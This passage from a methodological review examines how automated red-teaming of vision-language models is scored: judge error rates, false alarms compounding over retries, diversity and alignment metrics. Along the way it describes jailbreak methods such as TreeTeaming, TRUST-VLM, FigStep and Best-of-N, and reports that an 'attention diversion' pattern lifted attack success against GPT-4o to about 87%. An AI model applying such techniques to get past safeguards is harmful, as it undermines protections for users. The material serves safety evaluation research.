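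Calibrating a judge once and reusing the result for every target assumes that the judge has the same error rates on all of them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail on 50% of attacks and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the expected measured failure rates are 46% and 60%. Those figures imply a sensitivity of 0.76 and a false-positive rate of 0.16 on one system, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the other (our calculation). The apparent 14-point safety gap comes entirely from differences in the judge's error rates. Chouldechova and colleagues therefore want testers to report a judge's performance separately for each target and attack method.

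### TreeTeaming's check against human labels

Li and colleagues had three annotators label 200 randomly chosen VLM responses as harmful or safe, and used the majority label as the reference. Llama Guard 3, the judge used for their main results, matched the reference on 91% of responses, and GPT-4o-mini matched it on 94%.

The annotators' agreement with one another was 0.81 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure for three or more raters that allows for agreement by chance:

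kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The correction for chance agreement matters most when one label is rare. Suppose two annotators agree on 90% of responses. If each calls half of them harmful, they would agree on 50% by chance, and kappa is 0.80. If each calls only 5% harmful, they would agree on 90.5% by chance, and kappa falls slightly below zero. A kappa of 0.81 is high, so the human labels are a reasonably reliable reference. It measures only agreement between the annotators, so it is not evidence that Llama Guard 3 is accurate.

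The judge's 91% accuracy amounts to 18 mistakes in 200 responses, but its two error rates depend on how many of those were false alarms and how many were missed failures. Suppose 100 of the responses were harmful. If all 18 mistakes were false alarms, the sensitivity would be 100% and the specificity 82%, and a target that never fails would get a measured failure rate of 18%. If all 18 were missed failures, the specificity would be 100% and the same target would correctly get 0%. Accuracy also depends on the mix of responses. If the sample resembled TreeTeaming's final results, where 89.48% of attacks succeeded on average, a judge that called every response harmful would have been about 89% accurate.

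TreeTeaming shows how high accuracy can hide a weakness. Its consistency checker, which decides whether a test case follows its assigned strategy, agreed with a human annotator on 182 of 200 cases, also 91%. But it rejected only 12 of the 27 cases that the annotator considered off target (calculated from the published counts).

Li and colleagues also recalculated their success rates with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The rate against GPT-4o rose from 87.6% to 89.8%, and the rate against Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 61.6% to 61.4%. So the choice between the two judges has little effect on these results, although the judges would also agree if they made the same mistakes.

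### When the harm depends on the image

A judge may need the image as well as the text to recognize a failure. Suppose a customer photographs a list of suspects from a mystery, with one name circled, and asks, "Am I right?" If the assistant says yes, it gives away the ending, but a judge can't tell that from the question and reply alone. Llama Guard 2 and MD-Judge, the two classifiers in TRUST-VLM, take only text as input.

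Noe and colleagues measured how much the image helps. They gave Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-4o 400 responses that people had labelled, once with the image and once without it. In some runs they also supplied a human-written reference answer.

| Judge | Image | Reference answer | Sensitivity | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | No | No | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | Yes | No | 0.32 | 0.58 |
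| Gemini-3-Flash | Yes | Yes | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o | No | No | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | No | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | Yes | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Seeing the image helped both judges, but without a reference answer they still missed about two thirds of the harmful responses. Adding the reference answer helped more, but it also made GPT-4o start flagging safe, curt replies such as "no" because they differed so much from the detailed reference.

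Sensitivity divided by precision is the number of responses flagged per truly harmful one. By this calculation, if people found 40 harmful responses, Gemini-3-Flash with the image alone would flag about 22, and GPT-4o with both the image and the reference would flag about 93. The measured failure rate would differ by a factor of about four on the same responses.

People also find these cases harder. Annotators agreed less on responses to image-and-text prompts (kappa 0.68) than on responses to matching text-only prompts (kappa 0.81). GPT-4o rated GPT-5, a model from the same company, 0.85 points higher than people did, its largest overestimate. Noe and colleagues interpret this as favouritism towards its own family, but GPT-4o overrated another model by 0.71 points, so the evidence for this is weak.

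*Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), which covers models that take sound as well as images, got better results with a majority vote of five language models. The vote matched the human consensus on 92.2% of 500 responses, with a kappa of 0.82, close to the 0.84 between the annotators themselves. The harm may also have been easier to recognise than in the work of Noe and colleagues, who counted a response as unsafe even if it only passively allowed something dangerous, which is easy to miss.

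*MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a test of multimodal conversations, used a much weaker check. It compared the judge's average scores on 50 responses with the annotators' averages. On one measure, for example, the judge averaged 2.77 and the annotators 2.81. Averages can match even if the judge and the annotators disagree about every response, as long as the overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

### Two classifiers and repeated attempts

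TRUST-VLM counts a response as a failure if either of its two classifiers flags it, which catches more failures but includes the false alarms of both. If each classifier wrongly flags 5% of harmless responses and their errors are independent, the rule wrongly flags 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. That rate would be 5% if the classifiers always erred on the same responses and 10% if they never did. If each classifier independently catches 70% of harmful responses, the rule catches 91%. With the same independent classifiers, requiring both to flag a response would cut false alarms to 0.25% but catch only 49% of harmful responses.

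False alarms also accumulate over a round, because the round stops at the first positive verdict. Imagine a target that never fails and a judge that wrongly flags 2% of its replies. If the errors are independent, the retry formula puts the chance of at least one false alarm in k attempts at 1 − 0.98^k:

| Attempts allowed | Rounds wrongly scored as failures (arithmetic) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% |
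| 10 | 18.3% |
| 50 | 63.6% |

Real errors are rarely independent. If the judge wrongly flags certain subjects and each round sticks to one subject, the same rounds will trigger false alarms however often the generator retries. The share of rounds with a false alarm stays at 2% for any number of attempts if the errors overlap completely. If no round contains more than one false alarm, the share reaches 10% after five attempts and 100% after 50. TRUST-VLM keeps the same activity throughout a round, which should make the errors overlap and the share rise more slowly.

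The false-positive rate also depends on the kind of reply. Li and colleagues ran the fixed test cases of FigStep, a published attack, five times each, and counted a case as successful if Llama Guard 3 flagged any of the five replies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.00%, which means Llama Guard 3 raised no false alarms in 2,500 replies to 500 questions. A 2% false-positive rate would have produced about 50. Most of those replies were presumably plain refusals, which are easy to judge. Refining an attack moves the target model from plain refusals towards borderline replies, where a judge is more likely to be wrong.

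Stopping a round at the judge's first positive biases results most for the safest targets. A weak model usually fails within a few attempts, so the judge has little time to raise a false alarm. Rounds against a robust model last longer, which gives the judge many more chances to make a mistake and can make a safe model look more like an unsafe one.

Correcting a rate measured per round requires the judge's error rates per round. If each round has five attempts and the judge's errors are independent, a specificity of 98% per response becomes 90.4% per round. *Catching One in Five* warns against pairing a sensitivity measured on one unit with a rate observed on another.

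### Generators that exploit the judge's errors

In TRUST-VLM, the classifiers that score the final result also guide the search. When they classify a reply as safe, MD-Judge's analysis helps determine the generator's next instruction. The generator therefore moves towards whatever the classifiers flag, including harmless replies that look harmful, even if nobody intends this.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* uses the term "judge hacking" for attacks that appear to succeed because the judge mistakes harmless responses for harmful ones. Some attacks use the judge's score to improve their prompts. Others, such as Best-of-N, try up to 10,000 variations of a request, which gives the judge more chances to raise a false alarm. People labelled 6,642 responses that one automated judge had flagged and found only 1,437 of them (22%) harmful. (The paper prints 78% beside the harmful count and 22% beside the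 harmless one, but its counts and its description of the scores both indicate that the percentages are swapped.) On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other judges were on average only slightly more accurate than random guessing.

Those judges faced unusually hard cases, since one judge had already marked every response as harmful. They would do better on a normal mix with many plain refusals. Because nobody labelled the responses that the first judge had cleared, the study can't be used to estimate how many failures that judge missed.

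Checking each reported failure with a second judge that plays no part in the search removes many false alarms. If 63.6% of rounds against a target that never fails end in a false alarm, and an independent second judge wrongly flags 2% of those final replies, the measured failure rate falls to about 1.3% (63.6% × 2%). The second judge will also reject some real failures. A round that stopped on a false alarm might have found a real failure later, so the tester should resume such rounds rather than score them as unsuccessful.

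The second judge must also make different mistakes from the first. Chouldechova and colleagues chose the best of many responses using either the final judge itself or a separate scoring model. Using the separate model lowered the success rate only modestly, but this is limited reassurance because the two had learned from the same kind of data in the same way and probably shared many errors.

*Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026), which proposes a defence for VLMs, used both remedies. People checked 1,280 of the main judge's verdicts and agreed with more than 92% on average, and Llama Guard served as a second judge. Llama Guard ranked the new defence above its rival in every comparison, but one gap, 4.61% against 4.65%, was too small to be meaningful.

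A human audit should include responses that the judge cleared as well as those it flagged. Suppose a judge flags 300 of 1,000 responses, and people label a random 100 from each group without seeing the verdicts. They find 80 harmful responses among the flagged ones and 5 among the cleared ones. The estimated true failure rate is 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 27.5%. The judge's estimated sensitivity, the share of harmful responses that it flags, is (0.3 × 0.80) ÷ 0.275, or 87%. Using the raw counts would give 80 ÷ 85, or 94%, which is too high because the audit sampled a smaller fraction of the cleared responses than of the flagged ones.

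## Measuring diversity and counting distinct weaknesses

Even a perfect judge can only confirm that each response is harmful, not whether fifty harmful responses come from fifty problems or from one. Most papers address this question indirectly by measuring how much the test cases differ from one another, assuming that varied inputs expose varied weaknesses. The usual measures are easy to compute, but what they miss can change which method looks best.

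### Text diversity

The standard measure of text diversity is 1 minus the average Self-BLEU. BLEU comes from machine translation, where it scores a translation by how many of its word sequences also occur in reference translations. Self-BLEU scores each test case as if it were the translation, using all the other cases as references. Chen and colleagues take the measure from *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024), which applied it to prompts for text models and counted sequences of two to five words.

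Full BLEU combines several sequence lengths and penalises short texts, but pairs of neighbouring words are enough to show the calculation. Take three questions to the bookshop's assistant:

- A: Does the butler survive the final chapter?
- B: Does the butler survive the second chapter?
- C: Who is lying to the detective?

Four of A's six word pairs also occur in B, so A scores 4/6, or 0.67. B scores the same. C shares no pairs with either and scores 0. The average is 0.44, which gives a diversity of 0.56 (calculated here, like the variations below).

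Now replace B with "Will the manservant be alive at the end?" The new question means almost the same as A, but it has no word pair in common with A or C, so the diversity rises to 1.00. Self-BLEU can't recognise a paraphrase, and many generators work mainly by paraphrasing. Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *AutoRed*, found that prompts made by rewording or wrapping an existing harmful request stay close to the original in meaning. (Their evidence includes a two-dimensional plot of embeddings, which distorts distances, so it is only suggestive.)

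A larger set also tends to look less diverse, because extra references can add matches but can't remove any. Suppose a fourth question, "Is the final chapter lying to readers?", is added to the original three. It raises a new subject, whether the narrator is honest, yet the diversity falls from 0.56 to 0.41, mainly because every word pair in A now occurs in some other question. If Chen and colleagues computed diversity on the full collections, RTVLM's low text score is partly due to its size, because it has twice as many cases as JailBreakV-28K. Hong and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing 100 random subsets of 100 cases each and averaging the results.

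Meaningless text also scores well, because random words rarely form the same sequence twice. Hong and colleagues added a penalty for gibberish when they trained generators to write instructions. They also found that diversity rises with sampling temperature, which controls how random a language model's word choices are. Their highest temperature was 2.0, while Chen and colleagues ran TRUST-VLM's generator at 3.0, though they limited each choice to the 50 most likely tokens. Some of the generator's text diversity may therefore come from odd wording rather than new ideas.

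Comparing embeddings instead of word sequences catches most paraphrases, since two questions with the same meaning should have similar embeddings. The two measures don't always change together. When Hong and colleagues rewarded their generator for being more random, embedding diversity rose slightly and Self-BLEU diversity didn't change. Reporting both takes little extra work and shows whether a generator varies the meaning of its questions or just the wording.

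### Image diversity

For images, the usual measure of diversity is 1 minus the mean cosine similarity of their CLIP embeddings. The three photographs from the introduction have pairwise similarities of 0.96 (the two paperbacks), 0 (the bedside paperback and the garden) and 0.28 (the shelf paperback and the garden). The mean is 0.41, so the diversity is 0.59. The two paperbacks alone have a diversity of 0.04, so the irrelevant picture of a garden accounts for the entire increase. This is why a diversity score needs to be reported with an alignment score.

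Some implementations also compare each image with itself, which adds three similarities of 1 and lowers the result to 0.39. For n images, this multiplies the result by (n − 1)/n, a reduction of one third for three photographs and about 0.3% for 300.

Published formulas need a similar check. The appendix of Hong and colleagues divides the sum over all pairs by twice the number of cases instead of by the number of pairs. Taken literally, this formula gives 100 identical cases a diversity of −49 (calculated here for embeddings of length 1). Their code presumably averages correctly. *Auto-RT* (2025), which explores attack strategies for text models, has the same kind of error in its formula. Its "semantic diversity" is also an average similarity, so a higher value means a less diverse set. A quick test is to calculate a formula's value for a set of identical items.

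### Why published scores are hard to compare

| Test cases | Text diversity | Image diversity | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUST-VLM | 0.88 | 0.50 | Chen and colleagues |
| JailBreakV-28K | 0.81 | 0.44 | Chen and colleagues |
| RTVLM | 0.55 | 0.52 | Chen and colleagues |
| HADES | 0.91 | 0.32 | Chen and colleagues |
| HADES | 0.47 | 0.386 | Li and colleagues |
| TreeTeaming | 0.83 | 0.641 | Li and colleagues |

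HADES appears twice because both papers measured it, and its text diversity is 0.91 in one and 0.47 in the other. Both papers name the same formula. On the first figure HADES has more varied text than TRUST-VLM, and on the second it has about half as much. Neither paper explains the gap, which is far larger than the 0.05 between TRUST-VLM and TreeTeaming. Since Li and colleagues copied TRUST-VLM's scores from the original paper instead of measuring them again, that 0.05 is not evidence of anything. (Chen and colleagues also credit their method with better prompt diversity than HADES, but in their own table that is true only of the images.)

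Such gaps probably arise because papers score different parts of the prompt. TRUST-VLM places two generated hints inside a fixed template of about 95 words, and its diversity plots cover only the hints. If the hints add another 40 words, about 70% of the text is the same in every prompt, and the text diversity of the whole prompt would be roughly 0.26 instead of 0.88. This estimate assumes that the score depends only on the share of repeated words.

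TreeTeaming's comparison takes the opposite approach. It gives a text diversity of 0.00 to FigStep, MML and two other attacks that use fixed text. FigStep writes each harmful question into the image, so the 500 SafeBench questions vary only inside the images. These are all pictures of text, and their image diversity, measured with CLIP, is 0.075. The questions cover ten categories of harm, but the two scores together would suggest that FigStep asks the same thing 500 times.

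Scoring the complete prompt shows how easily a filter could recognise the attack by its wording, while scoring only the generated part shows how inventive the generator is. Both are reasonable, but a paper has to state which it used, and a comparison has to use the same one for every method.

Chen and colleagues suspect that RTVLM's image score is high because its photographs came from websites, while TRUST-VLM made all its pictures with a single image model. They also mention using ordinary users' inputs as a baseline for diversity, but they give no figure for it in their main results. Without that figure, readers can't judge whether 0.88 is high.

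### Why average distance stops rising

Suppose a set of test cases falls into m equally large clusters. Cases within a cluster are identical, and any two clusters are the same distance D apart. Draw two cases at random, allowing the same one twice. They come from the same cluster with probability 1/m, in which case their distance is 0. Otherwise it is D. The mean distance is therefore:

mean distance = (1 − 1/m) × D

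| Clusters | Mean distance (arithmetic) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 D |
| 6 | 0.83 D |
| 10 | 0.90 D |
| 100 | 0.99 D |

Going from 10 kinds of test case to 100 raises the score by only 0.09 D. TRUST-VLM tests six categories of harm, so a generator that wrote one test case per category and repeated each fifty times could still reach 83% of the maximum score. Scores within each category would reveal this repetition, and Chen and colleagues plot them alongside the overall score.

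The average also increases more with the distance between clusters than with their number. Two clusters pointing in opposite directions have a cosine of −1 and a distance of 2, which gives a mean of 1.00, while a hundred clusters at right angles to one another have a mean of 0.99. Finding out how many kinds of test case a set contains requires a measure that counts them.

### Clusters, the Vendi score and category coverage

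The most direct method is to group the embeddings with a clustering algorithm and count the groups. But K-means, the most common algorithm, needs the number of groups in advance, and other algorithms need a cut-off for how close two cases must be to share a group. Two testers with different settings will get different counts from the same data, so the clusters have to be fixed before anyone uses them to compare methods.

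The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng proposed in 2022, avoids that choice. It estimates an effective number of different items. The tester writes all pairwise similarities into a table, with 1s on the diagonal, divides every entry by the number of items n, and calculates the table's eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ. These are non-negative numbers that add up to 1 and show how the variation is spread over independent directions. The score is:

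Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ), where terms with λᵢ = 0 count as 0

If all the items are identical, one eigenvalue is 1, the rest are 0, and the score is 1. If no two items have anything in common, every eigenvalue is 1/n and the score is n. For the three photographs, the eigenvalues are 2/3, 1/3 and 0, and the score is 1.89. The two paperbacks count as little more than one picture and the garden as another, as a person would count them. For m equal clusters with zero similarity between them, the score is m, so it keeps rising with m after the mean distance levels off.

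The measures also treat uneven sets differently. Here are three invented sets of 100 cases, in which cases are either identical or completely dissimilar (arithmetic):

| Set | Clusters | Mean distance | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 different cases | 100 | 0.99 | 100 |
| 10 groups of 10 | 10 | 0.90 | 10 |
| One group of 95 and 5 single cases | 6 | 0.10 | 1.3 |

The last row shows why a single number is not enough. A developer would want to know about all six kinds of case, including the five that turned up only once. The cluster count includes all six. The five rare kinds barely affect the Vendi score, because it weights each kind by how common it is, but the score does reflect that 95% of the generated cases were of one kind.

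Category coverage uses a list of harms instead of embeddings and counts how many the tester triggered. *AutoRISE* (2026), in which an AI agent rewrites its own attack program for text models, counts a category as covered after three successes. It scores coverage separately from diversity and from novelty, the share of prompts that differ from those of the last three cycles.

Requiring three successes also protects against the judge's false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses and its errors are independent, 50 harmless responses in a category have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm, as in the earlier retry example, but only an 8% chance of producing three or more. However, category coverage has the weakness that broad categories are easy to cover. TRUST-VLM's lowest success rate against GPT-4o was 56.25%, for sexual content, so it covered all six of its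 categories, and any reasonably strong method would have done the same.

### One weakness, many failures

All of these measures describe how test cases look, but developers repair the weaknesses that cause failures. One weakness can produce any number of failures, just as one fault in a program can. A test that reports 95 failures in 100 rounds may have found anywhere from one to 95 weaknesses.

Suppose 90 of the bookshop's 95 spoilers occur because the assistant answers any question about a novel's characters, and the other five because it reads out the last page if a customer photographs it. The bookshop then has two weaknesses to fix. Fixing the first would cut the failure rate from 95% to 5%, and fixing only the second would cut it to 90%. Neither figure shows how many weaknesses there were, and the five rarer spoilers may be worse.

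Diversity scores can overstate or understate the number of distinct weaknesses. Failures on questions about the characters of ninety different novels look varied but share one cause, while two almost identical photographs might trigger different flaws. The surest way to group failures by cause is to repair one suspected weakness and rerun all the failing cases, because those that no longer fail probably depended on it. This is slow and imprecise with a VLM, since retraining changes many behaviours at once, and the papers discussed here rely on substitutes.

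### Measuring only the cases that fail

Measuring diversity over only the test cases that made the target fail takes almost no extra work, and it excludes cases that the target handled safely. Suppose a generator sends 80 completely different questions that the target answers well, plus one question that makes it fail, repeated 20 times. The mean distance is 0.95 over all 100 cases but 0 over the 20 failing ones. The distinction hardly matters for TRUST-VLM, which has an FDR of 95% on LLaVA-1.5, but it matters a lot for RTVLM, because about three quarters of its cases produced no failure.

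Hong and colleagues compute diversity only over test cases whose responses exceed a given toxicity threshold, and repeat the calculation for a range of thresholds. In one of their experiments, the test cases generated by ordinary reinforcement learning appeared quite diverse, but very few drew responses above the higher thresholds. They also point out that a handful of dissimilar cases can be diverse without covering much of the space where failures occur.

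If the diversity score counts only failures, it depends on the judge that identifies them, and false alarms can be very diverse. Hong and colleagues found 196 prompts to which Llama 2, a 2023 model trained to avoid toxic responses, gave replies that a classifier labeled toxic. In one published example, the model answered a harmless question about college football by saying that college football is not a real activity. The classifier gave this silly reply a 51% probability of being toxic, but few people would call it harmful. A collection of such false alarms would score high on diversity among failures while containing no weakness of the kind the tester was looking for.

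Diversity of the *responses* is no substitute either. When Hong and colleagues rewarded a generator for eliciting varied responses, it tended to send similar prompts repeatedly because the target answered them differently each time.

### Coverage among failures in robot tests

Robot tests make it easier to see where failures occur, because an object's position can be measured. In *FATE-VLA*, Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026) tested four models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. The robot had to pick up one of seven objects in a simulator, and a test counted as a failure if it didn't. These are therefore failures of skill, not harmful responses. Each method had ten runs of 200 tests.

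The paper reports the failure rate separately from two kinds of coverage. Trajectory coverage under failure divides the reachable positions into small regions and gives the share of regions in which a failing test took place. Failed object coverage is the share of objects with at least one failure. The table compares random tests with the method's best variant on each measure:

| Robot model | Failure rate, random → best | Trajectory coverage under failure, random → best |
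|---|---|---|
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% → 65.3% | 78.2% → 83.0% |
| EO-1 | 36.7% → 60.0% | 70.8% → 72.2% |
| π₀ | 54.0% → 73.7% | 72.1% → 77.4% |
| OpenVLA-7b | 95.3% → 97.5% | 63.2% → 70.1% |

For GR00T-N1.6, the method found about 131 failures per run instead of 71 (calculated figures), but coverage rose by less than five points. Most of the 60 extra failures must have fallen in regions where random testing had already found some. Kanwal and colleagues correctly describe the result as more failures and more diverse ones, but the number of failures rose much more than their diversity. A single combined score would have hidden this difference.

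Choosing varied scenes did little on its own to find more failures. GR00T-N1.6 failed on 36.5% of scenes when a baseline always chose the scene furthest from earlier ones, against 35.6% with random choice. The improvement came from a model that learned to predict which scenes would cause failures.

Coverage depends on the robot as well as the tester. OpenVLA-7b failed almost every test but had the lowest coverage under failure, because its tests reached only 66.8% of the regions. About 95% of the regions reached contained a failure (by calculation). Failed object coverage was close to its maximum for every method. With seven objects and 200 tests, even random testing averaged at least 95.7%.

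### Clusters of failures in in-car tests

*Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (Sorokin, Friedl and colleagues, 2026) applies clustering to VLMs that describe the inside of a car. Its tool, ISU-Test, renders scenes from a list of features, such as whether the driver wears a seat belt or which way a baby seat faces, and searches for scenes that the model describes wrongly. These wrong descriptions are factual errors too, though some would matter for safety.

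To assess how distinct the failures are, the paper pools the failing scenes from all methods, embeds them with CLIP and groups them with k-means. Each method's coverage score is the share of clusters in which it found at least one failure, and its entropy score measures how evenly its failures are spread over the clusters. Because the scenes are pooled, all methods are scored on the same clusters, which removes one source of arbitrary differences.

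When the models wrote captions, ISU-Test covered 86.35% of the clusters for Gemini-2.5-Flash, and random search covered 23.74%. Much of that gap probably arises because ISU-Test found more failures. The failure rates on either side of the paper's threshold imply that ISU-Test found between 32 and 97 failures per run and random search between 5 and 31. A method that finds so few failures can't cover many clusters, however varied the failures are. When the models answered fixed questions about the scene, both methods found plenty of failures and covered 100% of the clusters on all three general-purpose models. Drawing an equal number of failures from each method, as Hong and colleagues do, would measure variety separately from quantity.

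ISU-Test has the true features of every scene, so it can also show which ones a model got wrong, which comes much closer to identifying weaknesses. Against GPT-5-Chat it produced about 535 failing scenes per run (arithmetic). The failures filled every cluster and had an entropy of 97.48, apparently out of 100. But two mistakes made up 70% of the misclassifications: classifying happy drivers as serious (43%) and misjudging the direction of the baby seat (27%). Because the clusters reflected differences between pictures, such as lighting and luggage, a tester who looked only at coverage and entropy would have reported a broad range of problems.

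Harmful responses have no such list of true features. The closest equivalent is to record the attributes of each test case, such as its subject, image type and strategy, and check which ones correlate with failure.

### Strategy diversity

To score TreeTeaming's strategies, Li and colleagues embed each strategy's name and generated prompt with CLIP and compute two measures that they credit to *STAR*, a red-teaming method for text models. (CLIP's text encoder reads at most 77 tokens, so the end of a long description may have no effect on the result.)

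The first measure is nearest-neighbour distance. For each strategy, the tester finds the k most similar others and averages their distances from it. A small k reveals duplicates well. If 14 strategies are really seven identical pairs, with the same distance D between different pairs, the average at k = 1 is 0 because every strategy has a twin. At k = 13, the average covers all the other strategies and rises to 12/13 of D, or about 0.92 D, which almost hides the duplication.

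Li and colleagues set k to n − 1, so every other strategy counts as a neighbour. If their measure averages over the neighbours, it is the mean pairwise distance and levels off in the same way. They compare TreeTeaming with a "union set" of 15 published attacks and report that TreeTeaming's distance is 7.2% greater at 15 strategies. At five strategies, the union set's distance of 0.215 is higher than two of TreeTeaming's values, 0.205 and 0.200, although they describe TreeTeaming's advantage as consistent.

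The second measure, nearest-neighbour entropy, is meant to show how evenly the strategies are spread. Ordinary Shannon entropy for n items with shares p₁ to pₙ is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and it can't exceed ln n, the value for equal shares. The published figures lie very close to that limit:

| Strategies (n) | ln n | Union of published attacks | TreeTeaming against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.609 | 1.604 | 1.612 |
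| 10 | 2.303 | 2.282 | 2.301 |
| 15 | 2.708 | 2.694 | 2.705 |

Nearly all of the increase from top to bottom reflects the number of strategies. TreeTeaming's headline strategy diversity is 2.718, and any 15 evenly weighted items would have an entropy of 2.708. Some values are too high for Shannon entropy. The 2.731 against Gemma 3 would require 15.3 equally common strategies, but there are only 15. The measure must therefore be something else, perhaps an estimate that includes the distances, but the paper's description doesn't give a formula that would confirm this.

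Comparisons at the same n can still be informative. When Li and colleagues replaced the tree with an unstructured list of strategies, entropy against GPT-4o fell from 2.705 to 2.538, and the success rate fell from 87.6% to 71.8%. The drop in entropy is about fifteen times the gap between TreeTeaming and the union set, so there is stronger evidence that the tree helps than that TreeTeaming produces more variety than all the published attacks combined. Reporting entropy minus ln n would make such differences easier to see, since the values would be −0.003 for the tree, −0.170 for the list and −0.014 for the union set.

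Different strategies can still exploit the same weakness. Li and colleagues found a shared pattern, which they call attention diversion, in several strategies in their trees that had different names and used different kinds of image. When they added this pattern to two older, unrelated attacks, the success rates against GPT-4o rose from 3.40% to 87.50% and from 4.94% to 86.00%. Because the same addition made both attacks work, all of these strategies probably exploit one underlying flaw in the target. Counting strategies would then count that flaw several times, even though a developer would need to fix it only once.

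## Checking that a test case targets the intended harm

A varied set of failures helps a developer only if they are the kind the test plan covers. Suppose the bookshop is testing for spoilers, but one test case has drifted into a complaint about slow delivery. The assistant insults the customer, and the judge correctly marks the reply as harmful. This is a real failure, but it doesn't show whether the assistant reveals spoilers. A polite reply wouldn't show that either, but it would lower the measured failure rate and make the assistant seem less likely to give away endings than it is.

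Refinement makes a test case more likely to drift from the intended harm, because the generator keeps rewriting it until the judge flags something. TRUST-VLM tells its generator to keep to one activity per round, but the generator can fail to follow that instruction, so someone still has to check the finished test cases.

### Input, image and response

The check involves three questions:

- Does the input match the target harm?
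- Do the image and the text belong together?
- Does the harmful response concern the same harm?

The answers can differ for a single test case. A photograph of a cookery book paired with a question about its recipes is coherent but has nothing to do with spoilers. A question about the murderer's identity paired with a photograph of a garden is on target, but the image adds nothing, so the case is effectively a text-only test. A good test case can also get a reply that keeps the ending secret but insults the customer.

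Chen and colleagues describe alignment as coherence between the image and the text, but their measure compares each one with the planned activity, not with the other.

### Similarity to the planned activity

The measure is an average of cosine similarities over the test cases:

text alignment = average of cos(BERT embedding of the text, BERT embedding of the activity)

image alignment = average of cos(CLIP embedding of the image, CLIP embedding of the activity)

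Chen and colleagues report these scores for TRUST-VLM and three sources of comparison cases:

| Test cases | Text alignment | Image alignment |
|---|---|---|
| TRUST-VLM | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| HADES | 0.45 | 0.27 |
| JailBreakV-28K | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| RTVLM | 0.25 | 0.19 |

TRUST-VLM concludes from its scores that its images and texts are strongly aligned with each other. That doesn't follow, because two items can both resemble a third without resembling each other. If one model had embedded everything and a single test case had TRUST-VLM's two scores, the text would be about 41 degrees from the activity and the image about 75 degrees. The angle between text and image could then be anything from 34 to 115 degrees, which works out to a cosine anywhere from 0.83 to −0.43. Comparing the image with the text directly would take one more CLIP calculation per case.

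### Why 0.76 and 0.26 are on different scales

TRUST-VLM's image score of 0.26 is fairly high for CLIP, so the table doesn't show that its images are off target, even though its texts score higher. CLIP rarely gives an image and a text a high cosine, even when they match. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) used CLIP to score image captions in *CLIPScore* and generally saw cosines between roughly 0 and 0.4, which they multiply by 2.5 to spread the scores over the range from 0 to 1. Multiplying the table's cosines by 2.5 gives 0.65 for TRUST-VLM's images, 0.53 for JailBreakV-28K's and 0.48 for RTVLM's.

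The low values come from how CLIP learns. During training it receives an image with many captions and has to pick the right one. The probability it gives to a caption is:

probability = e^(τ × cosine with this caption) ÷ sum of e^(τ × cosine) over all captions

Here τ multiplies the cosines, so if τ is 100, a caption whose cosine is 0.05 higher than another's is e⁵, or about 148, times as probable. The ratio is the same whether the two cosines are 0.95 and 0.90 or 0.25 and 0.20, so training does little to push the cosines of matching pairs close to 1. *The Geometry of Compromise* (2026) describes the resulting geometry, in which images and texts occupy separate regions and matching pairs are aligned only locally. *Closing the Modality Gap Aligns Group-Wise Semantics* (2026) likewise finds that matching pairs score above non-matching ones but far from 1.

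Text scores have no fixed scale either. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) reports the average cosine between random pairs of online comments under three text models. It was 0.924 with DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, 0.520 with BGE and 0.111 with mpnet. A score of 0.76 would therefore be below the random average under DeBERTa but very good under mpnet. Chen and colleagues' BERT model gave RTVLM only 0.25, so it evidently doesn't give every pair a high score, but its average for random pairs is still unknown.

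Text length may also matter. In the same work, random pairs of comments with fewer than 15 words averaged 0.879 under DeBERTa, and pairs with more than 120 words averaged 0.970. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) tested a different model for this effect on 4,410 examples and found no correlation strong enough to change the cosine materially. The effect therefore seems to depend on the model, so testers have to check for it in the one they use.

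A simple control deals with most of this. Score every test case against its own activity, then against the activities of the other rounds, and report the difference. If the texts average 0.76 with their own activities and 0.70 with everyone else's, the measure barely distinguishes them. If the second figure is 0.20, the texts are clearly about what they were supposed to be about. (Both comparison figures are invented.)

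Even a well-calibrated cosine similarity measures subject matter more than intent. "Please tell me who the murderer is" and "Please don't tell me who the murderer is" share nearly every word, so their embeddings may be close, but only the first asks for a spoiler. Comparing images with text raises a similar problem. Hessel and colleagues found that CLIP preferred the true caption 87.2% of the time when the alternative had one wrong noun, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". But *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) argues that CLIP largely ignores how the words fit together when it compares an image with a text. A picture of the doctor poisoning the colonel might therefore match "the colonel poisons the doctor" about as well as it matches the correct caption.

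CLIP also did worse on news captions, which need background knowledge, than on literal descriptions. This matters for red-teaming because TRUST-VLM's images are meant to hint at an activity without showing it. A low image score can therefore mean that the picture is off target or just that it is subtle.

### Specific activities and broad categories

Another problem with the comparison between methods is that it scores test cases against different kinds of text. TRUST-VLM's cases are scored against the activity planned for each round, typically a full sentence. The other collections have no planned activities, so Chen and colleagues scored their cases against the name of the general harm category. They say in a footnote that this makes the metric "more challenging for our method".

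A test case can miss a specific description more easily than a broad one. For example, a question about the murderer in a different novel doesn't fit the activity "reveal who poisoned the colonel", but it still fits the category "spoilers". If a generator often drifted from one activity to another within the same category, scoring it against activities would be harsher than scoring it against categories.

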